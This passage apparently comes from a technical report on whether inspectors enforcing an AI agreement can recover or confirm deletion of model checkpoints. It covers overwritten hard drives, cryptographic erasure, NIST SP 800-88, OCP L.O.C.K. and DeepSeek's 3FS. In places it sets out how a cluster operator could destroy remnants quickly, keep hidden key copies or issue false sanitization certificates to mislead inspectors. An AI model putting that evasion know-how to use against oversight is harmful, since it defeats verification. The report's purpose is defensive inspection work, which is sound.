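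The most concrete claim of success comes from a forum thread, *Is all the "several passes" an Guttman theory a kind of hoax*. Paul Sanderson writes that he recovered data from a 650 MB drive, working on and off from 1994 to about 1998. He took the platters out, spun them on air bearings and lowered other read heads onto them. If the original head had drifted slightly out of line over the years, he could read down the side of a track and find what had been there before. Each sector carries check bits, so he could tell when a reading was right. He says this method would almost certainly not recover a complete drive, and he doubts that it works on modern drives, whose heads follow their tracks much more closely. He published no data, so this is only an anecdote, but the details are plausible and he had little reason to exaggerate.

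Reading platters outside their own drive has itself become harder. According to Forensics Wiki's *recovering overwritten data*, a 2005 paper found that differences between individual drives of the same kind complicate it considerably.

In 2008, Craig Wright, Dave Kleiman and Shyaam Sundhar wrote known data to hard drives, overwrote it and tried to read the earlier bits from microscope images of the disk surface. According to Wright's summary for SANS, *overwriting hard drive data*, they had a 92% chance of reading a given bit correctly on a pristine drive, which had held nothing before the test data. On a used drive, the chance was 56% under ideal conditions, compared with 50% for guessing.

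Recovering a longer piece without error requires every bit to be correct. If errors in different bits are independent, as assumed in the table, the probability of this is the single-bit probability raised to the power of the number of bits.

| Amount to recover without error | Used drive (56% per bit) | Pristine drive (92% per bit) |
|---|---|---|
| One byte (8 bits) | 1% | 51% |
| One kilobyte (8,000 bits) | 1 in 10^2014 | 1 in 10^290 |
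| 16-bit weights of Mistral Large 4 (2.1 TB) | 1 in a number with 4.2 trillion zeros | 1 in a number with 608 billion zeros |

Rebuilding a model from overwritten tracks is therefore impossible. The 92% per-bit recovery rate applies only to pristine drives, and a drive from a busy cluster is never pristine. Even at that rate, 8% of the bits would be wrong, which would corrupt about three out of four 16-bit weights and make the model useless.

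The table is less decisive about identifying a model, which does not require an error-free copy. If the inspector reads 8,000 overwritten bits at 56% accuracy and compares them with a declared model, about 4,480 would match, against about 4,000 by chance. A gap that large would practically never arise by luck, so in theory one kilobyte of inaccurate readings could tie a drive to a model.

This is very unlikely to work in practice. The drive writes bits to the platter in its own code, so the inspector would have to encode the declared model the same way before comparing. The 56% came from drives with far lower densities than today's, and a slight bias in the reading method could account for some of the six percentage points above chance. Wright and his co-authors concluded that such recovery was infeasible even on old drives and had been getting harder.

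Gutmann did not accept the study as a test of his paper. In a further epilogue, announced on the cryptography list by Geer (2009) in *Secure deletion*, he objected that it had mixed up two methods. His paper had proposed using the oscilloscope to subtract the new signal and the microscope to examine strips at the track edge, whereas the study used the microscope for the subtraction. The objection is fair but limited, and it means the study provides little evidence about track edges. But the strips there have been disappearing too, and Gutmann himself has written that they would be hard to find in any modern drive.

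Wei and colleagues, who had worked closely with several government agencies, wrote in 2011 that to their knowledge no one had publicly demonstrated bulk recovery from an overwritten hard drive, though they added in a footnote that there may have been secret demonstrations. There has very probably still been no public demonstration. Gutmann, who would be among the people most likely to know of one, wrote in *Magnetic media destruction question* in January 2026 that one can no longer mount platters on a test stand and read them with an oscilloscope, and that he had "no idea what the story is with current drives".

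Some practitioners remain cautious. In the same thread, Dušátko recommends three passes for most purposes and seven for sensitive data, because vibration and temperature changes may leave readable traces of the old data at the edges of tracks. He compares reading them to deciphering ten letters written on the same sheet with the same pencil. An agency with a large secret budget might do better than any published result, but an inspectorate could hardly count on that. Even a microscope that captured a full kilobyte every two minutes would need about 8,000 years to cover 2.1 TB.

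### What the overwrite does not reach

Ordinary, fully readable data in places that the overwrite missed is a much better prospect than faint magnetic traces.

Overwriting a file before deleting it works only if the file system puts the new data at the old addresses. Some file systems never do. ZFS, which many Lustre storage servers use, writes every change to a new location and then frees the old one. An operator who runs a file-shredding program there writes random data to new addresses and leaves the checkpoint intact. Overwriting every address on the drive avoids this problem.

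**Remapped sectors.** When a sector becomes unreliable, the drive assigns its address to a spare sector, and later writes go to the spare. Wei and colleagues note that overwriting may miss the retired sectors. These hold little data. A drive with 1,000 remapped sectors, which would be in poor health, has 4 MB in them, or 2 million 16-bit weights. That could be enough to identify a declared model if the sectors happened to contain part of it and were still legible. Their legibility is doubtful because the drive retired them for being hard to read. Reading them also requires the manufacturer's diagnostic commands or a repair laboratory's equipment.

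On some recent data-center drives, the operator can also retire a whole platter surface after its head fails and keep using the rest at reduced capacity. On a 30 TB drive with ten platters, one surface holds 1.5 TB. An ordinary overwrite cannot reach the retired surface, but an inspector might be able to read it by replacing the head assembly in a clean room.

**Hidden areas.** SATA drives have long had commands that make them report less capacity than they have. Computer makers used one such mechanism, the host protected area, for recovery software, and another, the device configuration overlay, to sell drives of different sizes as if they were identical. A wiping program that relies on the reported capacity misses the hidden part. The file system cannot write beyond the reported capacity, so a checkpoint would not end up there by accident, but it could be there if somebody reduced the capacity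 after the drive had been in use or hid a copy on purpose. An inspector can check quickly by querying each drive for its full capacity and comparing the result with the label.

**Shingled drives.** A hard drive's write head is wider than its read head, so shingled drives can fit more tracks on a platter by letting each track partly cover the one before, like shingles on a roof. The drive then cannot rewrite one track without damaging the next, so it has to write tracks from start to finish in groups called zones, which are often 256 MB in size.

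In one kind of shingled drive, the computer's software manages the zones. To reuse a zone, the software resets it, and the drive then treats it as empty. The old data stays on the platter until new data covers it, but the drive will normally no longer return it. This is much like flash after TRIM, and an inspector can't recover the data as easily as on a conventional drive. Recovery would again require modified firmware or the manufacturer's help.

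In the other kind, the drive manages the zones itself and hides them from the computer. It collects small writes in a cache on the platters, often tens of gigabytes, and moves them to their proper zones later. Some of these drives accept TRIM. A full overwrite in address order may go straight to the zones and leave old data in the cache. Large checkpoint writes probably bypass the cache too, so an inspector would be more likely to find file names and other small records there than weights. Those records would help with detection.

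**Heat-assisted drives.** The largest current drives use a laser to briefly heat the film while the head writes, because the film is too hard to magnetize when cold. Based on the physics, the heat should erase the old magnetization under the new track more thoroughly than an ordinary write does. The experiments described above used much older drives, so they did not test heat-assisted recording or the edges of shingled tracks.

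### How long an overwrite takes

Overwriting a 30 TB drive at a quoted speed of 270 MB/s takes 31 hours, but manufacturers quote the speed at the outer edge of the platter, and the rate falls to roughly half near the center. At an average of 200 MB/s, overwriting the drive takes about 42 hours. A cluster takes hardly longer than a single drive if its servers can keep all the drives writing at the same time.

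| Time since the operator started | Share of a 30 TB drive overwritten at 270 MB/s |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 3% |
| 6 hours | 19% |
| 12 hours | 39% |
| 24 hours | 78% |
| 31 hours | 100% |

The dispute over passes matters here. At the more realistic 200 MB/s, one pass takes a little under two days, seven take 12 days and Gutmann's 35 take two months. An operator who believes in seven passes and gets a week's notice will not finish, though the first pass will already have destroyed nearly everything an inspector could use. (NIST, too, considers a single pass enough for most purposes.)

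An operator who still has the checkpoint's files can erase them far more quickly. A 100 PB system made of 30 TB drives has about 3,300 drives. If a 12.6 TB checkpoint is spread evenly over all of them, each holds less than 4 GB of it and can overwrite that in about 15 seconds. This works only on a file system that writes in place. The index no longer shows where the thousands of copies deleted during the run were, so the operator has to overwrite all the free space to be sure of erasing them. An operator who plans ahead would overwrite each checkpoint before deleting it, which would roughly double the volume of checkpoint writes.

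With a few hours' notice, an operator can destroy the checkpoints it still has and a modest share of the older remnants. Spreading the overwriting evenly may damage every old checkpoint enough to prevent a rebuild, but most fragments will survive and can still be used for identification. Wiping programs usually start at the first address and work upward, so an inspector who arrives partway through should look at the high addresses first.

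The inspector should also cut the power at once. This permanently stops an ordinary wiping program, but a drive running its built-in Sanitize command will resume wiping when the power returns, so the laboratory has to deal with that before restarting the drive. The operator's faster options than overwriting are degaussing the drives, which wipes them with a strong magnetic field and ruins them, or erasing the keys if the drives encrypt their contents.

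## Erased encryption keys and the US sanitization guideline

Overwriting a 30 TB hard drive takes more than a day. If the drive encrypts everything it stores, the operator can instead make the data unreadable in under a second by erasing the encryption key, a method called cryptographic erasure. The encrypted data stays on the drive, but without the key it looks like random noise. The method also works on flash drives, where overwriting tends to miss old copies.

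### Data keys and wrapping keys

An encryption key is a short string of random bits used to scramble data so that only someone with the key can recover it. Storage systems mostly use AES, a US government standard, with keys of 128 or 256 bits. There are about 3.4 × 10^38 possible 128-bit keys. A machine that tried a billion billion of them every second would need about 11 trillion years to try them all.

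Most systems use two layers of keys. A data key encrypts the contents of the drive, and a wrapping key encrypts the data key. Without the second layer, an owner who wanted to change the password would have to re-encrypt all 30 TB. With it, the drive re-encrypts only the data key. On a single drive, the process usually goes like this:

1. The drive generates a random data key and encrypts everything it writes with it.
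2. The owner sets a password. The drive computes a wrapping key from the password and from then on stores the data key only in wrapped form.
3. Each time the drive starts up, the owner or a key server supplies the password. The drive unwraps the data key and holds it in working memory until the power goes off.
4. To erase the drive, the operator orders it to destroy the data key. Destroying the wrapping key has the same effect, as long as no other wrapping key opens the same data key and no unwrapped copy remains.

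With 256-bit AES in the mode that drives normally use, a data key takes up 64 bytes. The data keys for the 3,300 or so drives of a 100 PB system would total about 200 KB. If a single 32-byte wrapping key protects all of them, erasing those 32 bytes makes the whole 100 PB unreadable.

A self-encrypting drive encrypts and decrypts data in its own controller, and its owner cannot turn the encryption off. If the owner has not set a password, the drive decrypts its contents for any computer that reads it, and an inspector can look for remnants of deleted files as on any other drive. If the owner has set a password, the drive locks itself whenever it loses power.

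This complicates the advice to cut the power quickly to stop wiping programs and garbage collection. On a running cluster the drives are unlocked, and if the servers encrypt data in software, the data keys are in their main memory. Unplugging the machines locks the drives and erases those keys. An inspector should first find out what encrypts the storage and who holds the keys, then copy the most important files while the system is still running. If a wiping program is already running, the inspector may have to choose between losing files to it and losing access to the encrypted data.

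### What NIST's guideline covers

The US guideline on erasing storage is NIST's *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (SP 800-88). Chandramouli and Hibbard (2025), who work at NIST and Samsung Semiconductor, wrote its second revision, which NIST published on 26 September 2025 to replace the 2014 edition. The guideline is meant for US federal agencies. Companies are not obliged to follow it, but many do, according to Jetico's *NIST SP 800-88 Guidelines for Media Sanitization Explained* (2021, updated September 2026).

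The 2014 edition contained instructions for wiping particular kinds of device. The new edition is mostly about how an organization should run a sanitization program, including who decides, which methods it accepts, and which records it keeps. For the techniques themselves, NIST now refers readers to the IEEE 2883 standard, National Security Agency (NSA) specifications, or another standard the organization has approved. NIST kept and expanded its own guidance only for cryptographic erasure.

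IEEE, the engineers' association, published IEEE 2883 in 2022. Suhler (2023) explains in *IEEE Security in Storage Working Group* that its writers were dissatisfied with standards that had no mandatory requirements, since claiming to comply with such a standard means nothing. Hatfield (2022) says in *IEEE 2883 Standard* that it includes techniques for each medium and type of connection, requirements for claiming conformance, and directions for using cryptographic erasure properly. A companion, IEEE 2883.1, followed in 2025. SNIA, a storage industry trade association, says in *Storage Security Shake Up* that the companion helps organizations choose among the methods.

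Jetico, which sells wiping software, summarizes the techniques that IEEE 2883 accepts. The last column of the table follows from how the drives work.

| Drive | To clear it | To purge it | What a purge leaves on the drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard drive | One overwrite | The drive's own overwrite command, degaussing, or cryptographic erasure if it encrypts itself | Encrypted data after cryptographic erasure, otherwise nothing usable |
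| SATA flash drive | Overwrite | Block erase or cryptographic erasure | Blank cells after a block erase, encrypted data after cryptographic erasure |
| NVMe flash drive | Overwrite or the Format command | Block erase or cryptographic erasure | The same |

Cryptographic erasure is the only purging technique that leaves data for an inspector to collect. On a flash drive, even the encrypted data may not last, because the drive can treat it as invalid and erase it during garbage collection.

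The revision also advises against the old practice of overwriting hard drives many times, in some cases up to 39, according to *NIST 800 88 R2 Media Sanitization Guidelines* by BitRaser, another vendor of erasure software. Chandramouli and Hibbard explained in a draft that NIST put out for comment in July 2025 that the extra passes add very little protection, and that an organization that needs more should purge or destroy the drive. BitRaser also reports that the final text treats a plain overwrite of a flash drive with overprovisioning as a reason to doubt that the sanitization worked.

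### The conditions for erasing a key

The final text groups its guidance on cryptographic erasure under five headings: strength, applicability, key sanitization, quality of the implementation, and traceability. BitRaser's summary gives the main conditions:

- The cryptography must offer at least 128 bits of strength.
- The system must have encrypted all the sensitive data on the device. Readable data needs another method.
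- The operator must erase every related key, including wrapping keys and keys from which the system derives others.
- The method may be unsuitable if anyone has backed up the keys, placed them in escrow (deposited them with a third party) or stored them outside the device.
- The operator must document the erasure, including the device, its encryption settings, the handling of the keys and any errors.

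According to NIST's announcement, the revised guideline clarifies when keys managed outside the device are potentially acceptable. This matters for large clusters because their keys usually come from a central server.

An inspector can use the same list to check whether the operator made a mistake, such as switching on encryption late, forgetting a backup of the keys, or losing track of a second wrapping key. If the operator kept the records NIST recommends, the records should show which mistake to look for first.

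In the July draft, Chandramouli and Hibbard also listed ten things that a buyer should learn from a drive's manufacturer before relying on the method. These include how the drive generates its keys, which areas it leaves unencrypted, and what it does if it cannot erase a key. The draft includes a sample statement for an imaginary hard drive.

The imaginary drive keeps its device logs after cryptographic erasure. Real drives commonly record how many bytes they have written over their lifetime. A three-month run that saved 5,000 checkpoints of 12.6 TB would write 63 PB, or about 15 TB per drive if it used one local drive for each of 4,096 GPUs. This total doesn't show what the data was, and other work also adds to it. But if thousands of drives had each written about the same amount in a few months, an operator who claimed to have only served a finished model would need to explain why.

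If the imaginary drive finds a defect where it stores the key, it tries to rewrite that spot and reports success if everything else went well. A copy of the key could therefore survive in a damaged spot on a drive that reported a successful erasure. This must be rare, and recovering the key would take a laboratory. But it might happen across thousands of drives, and one such drive would yield a readable fragment.

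### Verification, validation and the certificate

The revision separates two checks after sanitization. Verification determines whether the technique ran to completion. For a software tool or drive command, this usually means checking the completion status and any errors. Validation determines whether the result is good enough for data of that sensitivity. Jetico gives the example of an operator who degausses a flash drive. The machine finishes normally, so the step passes verification, but it fails validation because a magnetic field does not erase flash.

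According to both vendors, the revision no longer expects an organization to read back any of the drive after clearing or purging, unless its own policy requires it. This saves a lot of time but makes the records weaker evidence. One drive in the San Diego experiments returned a success code but erased nothing, and it would pass a check of the status code alone. An operator could hold a full set of certificates issued in good faith for drives that still contain a model. An inspector who finds them should still read a sample of the drives.

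NIST recommends a certificate for every device sanitized. BitRaser lists what goes on it:

- the manufacturer, model and serial number of the device, its type and where it came from
- the method and the technique, for instance purge by cryptographic erasure
- the tool and its version
- how the operator verified the result
- the name, position, contact details and signature of the people who checked it, with the date and place

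A sanitization certificate does not record what was on the drive, so it cannot identify a model and can support detection only alongside other evidence. It is most useful to an inspector because it lists people who can answer questions. It is also dated, so the certificates would show if an operator had sanitized 3,000 drives in the two days after an inspectorate gave notice.

The July draft also let an operator record whether backups of the data exist and where they are. This was optional, so a secretive operator would leave it blank, but an ordinary IT department that has never thought about inspections may well fill it in.

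Chandramouli and Hibbard also point out in the draft that certificates show that particular devices were sanitized, but not that the organization sanitized all its devices, unless it also tracked them from the day they arrived. An inspector can check for missing drives by comparing the serial numbers on the certificates with purchase records from the operator or the drive manufacturer. If an operator bought 3,300 drives, still has 3,000 and has certificates for 290, ten drives are missing.

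An operator who wants to deceive an inspector can write false sanitization certificates or not write any. The inspector can at least check false certificates against the drives. NVMe drives, for example, record the status of their most recent sanitize operation, so a certificate claiming a purge would be suspect if the drive had no such record.

### When an erased key does not erase the data

Destroying an encryption key may not protect checkpoints written before encryption began. If an operator stores checkpoints on ordinary drives and later turns on software disk encryption, the software reads each block, encrypts it and writes it back to the same address. On a conventional hard drive, this overwrites the readable version, but a flash drive keeps that version in an old page until garbage collection erases it. Destroying the key does not affect the old page. Self-encrypting drives avoid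 this problem because they never store the data in readable form.

A drive can divide its capacity into separate sections, called namespaces on NVMe drives, and encrypt each with a different key. Suhler (2024) notes in *Storage Sanitization Recent Evolution* that cryptographic erasure can then remove one namespace even if its data is mixed with data from others. This lets an operator delete one model and keep using the drive, but any file that a user or program copied to another namespace survives. BitRaser reports that the NIST revision prefers sanitizing whole devices because it is hard to verify that nothing sensitive was stored elsewhere on the drive.

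Even good encryption gives no protection if an attacker can guess the key. In 2015, Gunnar Alendal, Christian Kison and a third researcher who published as modg examined a series of Western Digital external hard drives. Some had generated their factory keys from such poor random numbers that an ordinary computer could search through the possibilities. Erasing the key on such a drive would achieve little, because an inspector could find it again by the same search.

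In *Self-Encrypting Deception* (2019), Carlo Meijer and Bernard van Gastel of Radboud University in the Netherlands examined how the firmware of seven self-encrypting consumer flash drives from Crucial and Samsung protected the data key. On several of the drives, the key did not depend on the owner's password. The firmware only checked the password before allowing access, so anyone who could change the firmware's behavior could read the data without the password.

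This kind of flaw would let an inspector open a drive that the operator has locked but not erased. It does not help once the drive has destroyed the data key, because the firmware no longer has a key to use.

They also found that one Samsung model stored its data key in flash that was subject to wear leveling. When the owner set a password, the drive wrote a new, wrapped copy of the key, but the old unprotected copy could remain elsewhere in the flash, like any other outdated page. An old key could survive in the same way when a drive replaces its key during an erasure. In the July draft, Chandramouli and Hibbard wanted manufacturers to explain what happens to the earlier copy of a key each time a drive wraps it again.

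Meijer and van Gastel warned the manufacturers in 2018, before making their findings public. Crucial released new firmware, and Samsung updated its portable drives and advised owners of its internal ones to use encryption software instead. The problem also affected Windows, whose disk encryption relied on the drive's own encryption where it was available. In 2019 Microsoft changed the default so that Windows does the encryption itself.

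The study tested consumer drives from the 2010s, so it cannot show how common such faults are in current data-center drives. For the drives tested, a manufacturer's claim of encryption could not be relied on alone, and checking it took specialists a lot of work for each model. An inspectorate would have to repeat that work for each drive model it encounters, though a large cluster will usually contain only a few.

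### Keys held by a cloud company

Cryptographic erasure is the only form of sanitization in NIST's scheme that is viable for cloud storage, according to BitRaser. Cloud customers have no physical access to the drives, so they can't degauss them, and their data may be on hundreds of drives.

The large cloud companies encrypt stored data by default. Google, for instance, cuts files into chunks, encrypts each chunk with its own data key, and wraps the data keys with other keys in a central service, according to its documentation. The cloud company manages the wrapping keys unless the customer chooses otherwise, so a customer that wants to be able to erase them has to choose a key it controls.

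Deleting such a key is deliberately slow, because a customer who deletes one by mistake loses everything it protects. Amazon's key service waits seven to 30 days, 30 by default. During that time nobody can use the key, but the customer can cancel the deletion. Google's service also waits 30 days by default. Microsoft's keeps a deleted key for seven to 90 days, and a customer can configure it so that nobody can remove the key sooner.

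An inspectorate that acts within the waiting period could have the deletion canceled and recover every checkpoint intact. It would need legal authority over the cloud company or cooperation from the customer, and it would have to learn of the deletion within days or weeks. This is one of the few situations in which a deleted model can be recovered in full.

The cloud companies can also log requests to use a key. A log showing the same key in use every half hour for three months, alongside large writes, would help detect a training run even after the key was gone. The logs often expire after a few months unless the customer arranges to keep them.

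### Why an inspector cannot confirm that a key is gone

Suppose an operator tells an inspector that it has erased the keys to a 100 PB storage system. The inspector reads the drives and finds data that looks random. The drives would look the same if the operator had first copied the keys to a memory card, because erasing one copy of the keys doesn't change the encrypted data.

The missing copy of the key could be almost anywhere, because a 32-byte key fits on a slip of paper and a patient person could memorize it as 24 words. A copy may also exist without anyone having meant to hide it. A cluster operator can't type in thousands of passwords after every power failure, so a key server supplies them, and a careful operator backs up that server because losing it means losing all the data. These backups are a nuisance to track down for an operator that follows the guideline, and an inspector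 should ask for them first.

No test of the drives can prove that a key no longer exists, although an inspector who obtains a key can prove within seconds that it works by decrypting a block into sensible data. Wei and colleagues raised a version of this problem in 2011. They considered it too optimistic to assume that drive makers would erase keys properly, given the faults they had found in the ordinary erase commands, and they pointed out that taking a drive apart would not verify the erasure.

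If inspectors searching for evidence of a forbidden model can't tell whether a copy of the key survives, they don't know whether it is worth pressing the operator for it. The same uncertainty prevents inspectors from certifying that an operator has destroyed a forbidden model, because the operator may be able to recover it later.

### Three proposals for verifiable erasure

The San Diego group proposed a procedure called SAFE (Scramble and Finally Erase) in 2010. The drive encrypts everything from the start. On command, it first destroys the key, which protects the data within moments, and then erases every flash block, including the spare capacity. It then stays in a state that lets a laboratory remove the chips and confirm that they are blank.

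The last two steps remove the need to trust that no one kept a copy of the key, because a copy can't decrypt anything on the drive if no encrypted data is left there. But checking this requires dismantling drives, which usually ruins them, so an inspector would check only a sample. If 33 of 3,300 drives had failed to erase, dismantling 300 drives chosen at random would miss all 33 about 4% of the time. SAFE also doesn't address encrypted copies that the operator made beforehand and stored elsewhere.

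After a sanitize command, a flash drive normally returns zeros for every read, as it does after TRIM, so an inspector can't tell what the flash still holds. Since 2024, the NVMe standard has included an optional media verification state, which a drive can enter after sanitizing and in which reads return the actual contents of the flash. When the reader has finished, the drive leaves this state and resumes normal operation.

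Reading the flash by address is much cheaper than removing the chips, and an inspector could do it on every drive in a cluster at once. A drive that still returned fragments of a checkpoint after a block erase would fail the check. The check is less informative after cryptographic erasure, because the inspector sees noise whether or not a copy of the old key exists elsewhere. The inspector also has to trust the firmware to show the real contents of the flash, and reads by address probably cannot cover all the spare capacity at any one time. The check is useful for catching honest mistakes and faulty drives, but not for catching an operator that has tampered with the firmware.

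In 2025 the Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares designs for data-center hardware, published OCP L.O.C.K., a design for key handling in drives. Google, Microsoft, Samsung, Kioxia and Solidigm contributed to it. The design puts the keys in a small, separate block of the drive's controller, and anyone can examine the block's design. The drive's main firmware, which is secret and much larger, selects the key for the block to use but never has access to the data key. Flaws like those that Meijer and van Gastel found in firmware would therefore not expose the data key.

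In this design, the data key depends in part on a secret held in a hardware block. Destroying that secret makes all the drive's data unreadable, even to someone who kept every password. The block can also issue a signed statement about the state of the secret. This comes closer than anything else to proof that a key is gone, because nobody could have copied it out if the hardware matches the published design.

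A drive built this way can also make the data key depend on several outside keys held by different parties, all of which are required. In principle, an inspectorate could hold one, and then neither it nor the operator could read a sealed checkpoint without the other's consent. The companies behind the design wanted to protect customers' data on lost or retired drives, and nobody seems to have tried using it for inspections. It covers only data on drives that have the block, so it would take years to reach most clusters. An operator who copied the weights elsewhere before destroying the secret would still receive a truthful statement that the secret no longer exists.

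All three proposals are bad for recovery. They would give an inspector good evidence that a model is gone from a set of drives, but SAFE and a block erase under NVMe would also remove the encrypted data that the inspector might otherwise take away.

### Taking the encrypted data and asking for the key later

An inspector who can't decrypt a storage system can still make a complete copy of each drive, which forensic examiners call an image. The image is useless without the key, but the key may turn up later. The operator may hand it over under legal or diplomatic pressure, a former employee may have kept it, or it may be on a forgotten backup of the key server.

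If a key turns up, the inspector can recover far more than by carving. All the live files are available, in order and with their names, so the inspector can rebuild any checkpoint the operator had not deleted. Deleted checkpoints are recoverable to the extent that their blocks have not been reused, as on an unencrypted drive. All three levels of recovery are possible with the key, but without it the inspector has only the drive's logs and any records kept elsewhere.

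The operator also can't deceive the inspector with a false key. Decrypting with the wrong key produces only noise, and it is not feasible to construct a key that turns a terabyte of encrypted weights into a terabyte of innocent data. An operator can still hand over the keys to some drives and claim to have lost the rest. The inspector should therefore match keys to drives by serial number and pay most attention to the drives whose keys are missing.

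How to make the image depends on what does the encrypting:

- If the servers encrypt the data in software, the drives hold the encrypted version and return it to anyone. The inspector can copy them through their normal connection, all at the same time. The keys exist outside the drives, so a backup is likely.
- If the drives encrypt themselves, a locked drive refuses to return anything, and one that has erased its key returns zeros or noise. The encrypted data is still on the platters or chips, but the inspector has to take the drives themselves. The data key has normally never left the drive, so if the drive really has destroyed it, no backup exists. A key server can supply only the password or wrapping key.

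An inspector who can choose what to copy first should start with software-encrypted storage, because its keys are the most likely to turn up later. Drives that only locked when they lost power are also worth keeping, because the key server's backup may be enough to unlock them. Drives that have carried out a cryptographic erasure should come last.

Taking the drives may be easier than copying them. A hard drive weighs about 0.7 kg, so the 3,300 drives in a 100 PB system would weigh a little over two tonnes and fit in one truck, while a copy would need another 100 PB of storage. But the operator would lose the use of its hardware and would probably object strongly. Sealing the drives in place is a compromise if the operator can spare them and the inspectorate trusts its seals.

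An operator asked for keys can always claim that it erased them under its normal policy. The records NIST recommends make it possible to check this claim. If a certificate gives an erasure date and the key server's log shows a request for the same key a week later, the certificate is false. If the records agree with each other, with the drives' own logs and with the purchase records, the operator is probably telling the truth, though it could still have a written copy of the keys. If there are no records, the consequences depend on whether the agreement required the operator to keep the keys or the data.

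## A storage cluster for AI training: DeepSeek's 3FS

A large cluster divides each checkpoint among thousands of drives, so an inspector who takes one drive gets small pieces of many files but no complete file. The file system determines which pieces go to which drive and when new data may replace them. Most AI companies have published little about their storage, but in February 2025 DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, published the code of its Fire-Flyer File System (3FS). DeepSeek had used 3FS since at least 2019, according to Tom's Hardware.

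### The cluster

An, Bi and colleagues (2024), in *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC*, describe the cluster that DeepSeek built around 3FS. It has 10,000 Nvidia A100 GPUs in about 1,250 computers, and 180 separate storage servers with 16 NVMe flash drives each. The 2,880 drives hold 15.36 TB apiece, or 44 PB in total. DeepSeek's *Fire-Flyer File System*, the guide that accompanies the code, gives the drive size as 14 TiB, which is the same capacity in binary units. (A TiB is about 1.1 TB and a PiB about 1.13 PB.)

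3FS keeps more than one copy of everything, so no data is lost when a drive fails. Accounts differ on the number of copies. *An Intro to DeepSeek's Distributed File System* shows three, and so does a small test installation described on the technology site BestHub, where the number is an option in the setup command. DeepSeek's own cluster keeps two, judging by its capacity. An and colleagues report over 20 PiB of usable space with mirrored data. Two copies would leave 19.6 PiB, which is close to that figure, and three would leave only 13 PiB.

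The write speed is less certain. An and colleagues measured reads at 8 TB/s but give no total for writes. They report that checkpoints are saved at over 10 GiB/s per node, without specifying whether a node is a storage server or a computer with GPUs. If they mean storage servers, all 180 together write about 1.8 TiB/s. If they mean computers with GPUs, the network limits writes to 4.5 TB/s, because the storage servers can receive 9 TB/s in total and must receive two copies of every byte.

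### How 3FS stores a checkpoint

In DeepSeek's cluster, the GPUs copy the weights and optimizer state to their host computers' main memory, and the hosts write them to 3FS, typically every five minutes. An and colleagues don't mention a copy on local drives. The host computers are therefore a less promising place to look for remnants than those in a cluster that saves locally first.

3FS cuts each file into chunks of equal size. The operator sets the chunk size for each directory, and *Analysis of DeepSeek 3FS Storage Service Architecture and Design*, by AntData, a data team at the Chinese company Ant Group, gives a range of 64 KB to 64 MB. The system then spreads the chunks over many drives (striping) using chains, which are fixed groups of storage areas on different servers. Every member of a chain holds the same chunks. For each file, the metadata service picks a starting point in the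 list of chains, and the file's chunks go to the next several chains in turn. The first server in a chain writes the chunk and passes it to the next server.

If the chunks are 4 MB, a 12.6 TB checkpoint, the size of the training state for a model like Mistral Large 4, splits into about 3.2 million chunks, or 6.3 million with the second copies. If these are spread evenly, each drive gets about 2,200 chunks, or 8.8 GB.

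This is 0.07% of the checkpoint, far too little to rebuild the model, but it contains over 700 million 32-bit weights. An inspector who only needs to identify a model the operator has declared could therefore take a single storage server, whose 16 drives would hold about 1% of the checkpoint. To rebuild a model, the inspector needs nearly all the servers, because 90 of the 180, chosen at random, would together hold copies of only about three quarters of the chunks.

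3FS stores the names, sizes and layouts of files in FoundationDB, a database that runs on several machines. Each storage area also has its own small database, which records where every chunk lies on the drive. Each chunk's label combines its file's number with the chunk's position in that file, so an inspector can use a storage server's own records to tell which chunks belong together and in what order, even if the FoundationDB database is gone.

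### What happens when someone deletes it

Deleting a checkpoint only adds a request to a queue. According to *An Intro to DeepSeek's Distributed File System*, a garbage collector in the metadata service works through the queue, removes the data from the storage servers, and then deletes the directory entry and the inode, the record that describes the file. The file's contents are intact until the collector reaches it. This collector is separate from the garbage collection inside each flash drive.

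DeepSeek has not published how long requests usually wait, but it is probably seconds or minutes on a quiet system and longer after someone deletes thousands of checkpoints at once. An inspector who arrives during such a cleanup should have the metadata service stopped immediately.

3FS may be designed to keep some deleted files longer. RepoPilot's *deepseek-ai/3FS* (2026), an automatically generated summary of the code, lists a component named trash_cleaner. The name suggests that users can move files to a trash folder, which a program empties later. An inspector should check for such a folder, though the name doesn't show that DeepSeek uses one.

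Once the garbage collector has finished, the checkpoint no longer appears in any listing. The remaining traces are in the storage servers' databases, the space its chunks occupied, and the flash itself.

The database on each storage area, RocksDB, records a deletion as a new entry and removes the old record only when it later merges its files. This might take hours or days on a busy server, and perhaps much longer on an idle one. Until then, the old record gives the deleted chunk's label and location. Even if the chunk is gone, thousands of such records with consecutive numbers would help to show that a very large file had been there.

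The chunk's space becomes free, but its contents stay until something replaces them. According to AntData, 3FS manages space in groups of 256 chunks of the same size and puts each new chunk in the fullest group that still has room. A background task moves the remaining live chunks out of groups that are mostly empty. When a group has no live chunks left, 3FS tells the storage server's local file system that it no longer needs that space, an operation called punching a hole. Anyone who then reads that part of the file gets zeros.

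With 4 MB chunks, a group is about 1 GB. A checkpoint writes 8.8 GB to each drive at once, so it probably fills several groups nearly by itself, and deleting it empties them. An inspector reading through the server's normal software would then find zeros soon after the deletion. If several training runs write at the same time, their chunks share groups, and parts of a deleted checkpoint may survive in groups that are still in use.

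Punching a hole leaves the data on the flash drive unchanged unless the local file system also sends TRIM. DeepSeek's setup instructions format the drives with XFS, a standard Linux file system, and their mount command does not turn on immediate TRIM. If the operator followed these instructions, the old data stays readable at its old addresses until XFS reuses the space or a scheduled TRIM job runs. An inspector should therefore check that no TRIM job is about to run, then copy the raw drives. After TRIM, recovery is as uncertain as on any other flash drive.

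Overwriting a checkpoint file before deleting it does not erase the original data on 3FS, just as on ZFS. AntData explains that when a write modifies an existing chunk, 3FS puts the data in a newly allocated one.

Every chunk also has a second copy on another server, and the data is lost only when both copies are gone. But both servers receive the same writes for their chain and run the same software, so they may well reuse the same spaces at about the same time.

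### How quickly new data covers the old

The time the cluster needs to write as much data as it can hold is a rough measure of how long remnants last. The table uses 20 PiB of usable space and the 12.6 TB checkpoint. The half-hour interval is an assumption for a model of this size, and the five-minute interval is DeepSeek's practice.

| What the cluster is writing | Time to write 20 PiB |
|---|---|
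| Data at the network limit of 4.5 TB/s | 1.4 hours |
| Data at 10 GiB/s per storage server | 3.2 hours |
| A checkpoint every 5 minutes | 6 days |
| A checkpoint every 30 minutes | 37 days |

The times in hours assume an operator who is deliberately destroying the remnants and doing nothing else. This is much faster than on the hard drives in a large cluster, where one pass takes a day or two. It also causes little wear, since drives of this class can typically take about one full write a day for several years. An operator given one day's notice could therefore overwrite nearly all the free space on a flash cluster.

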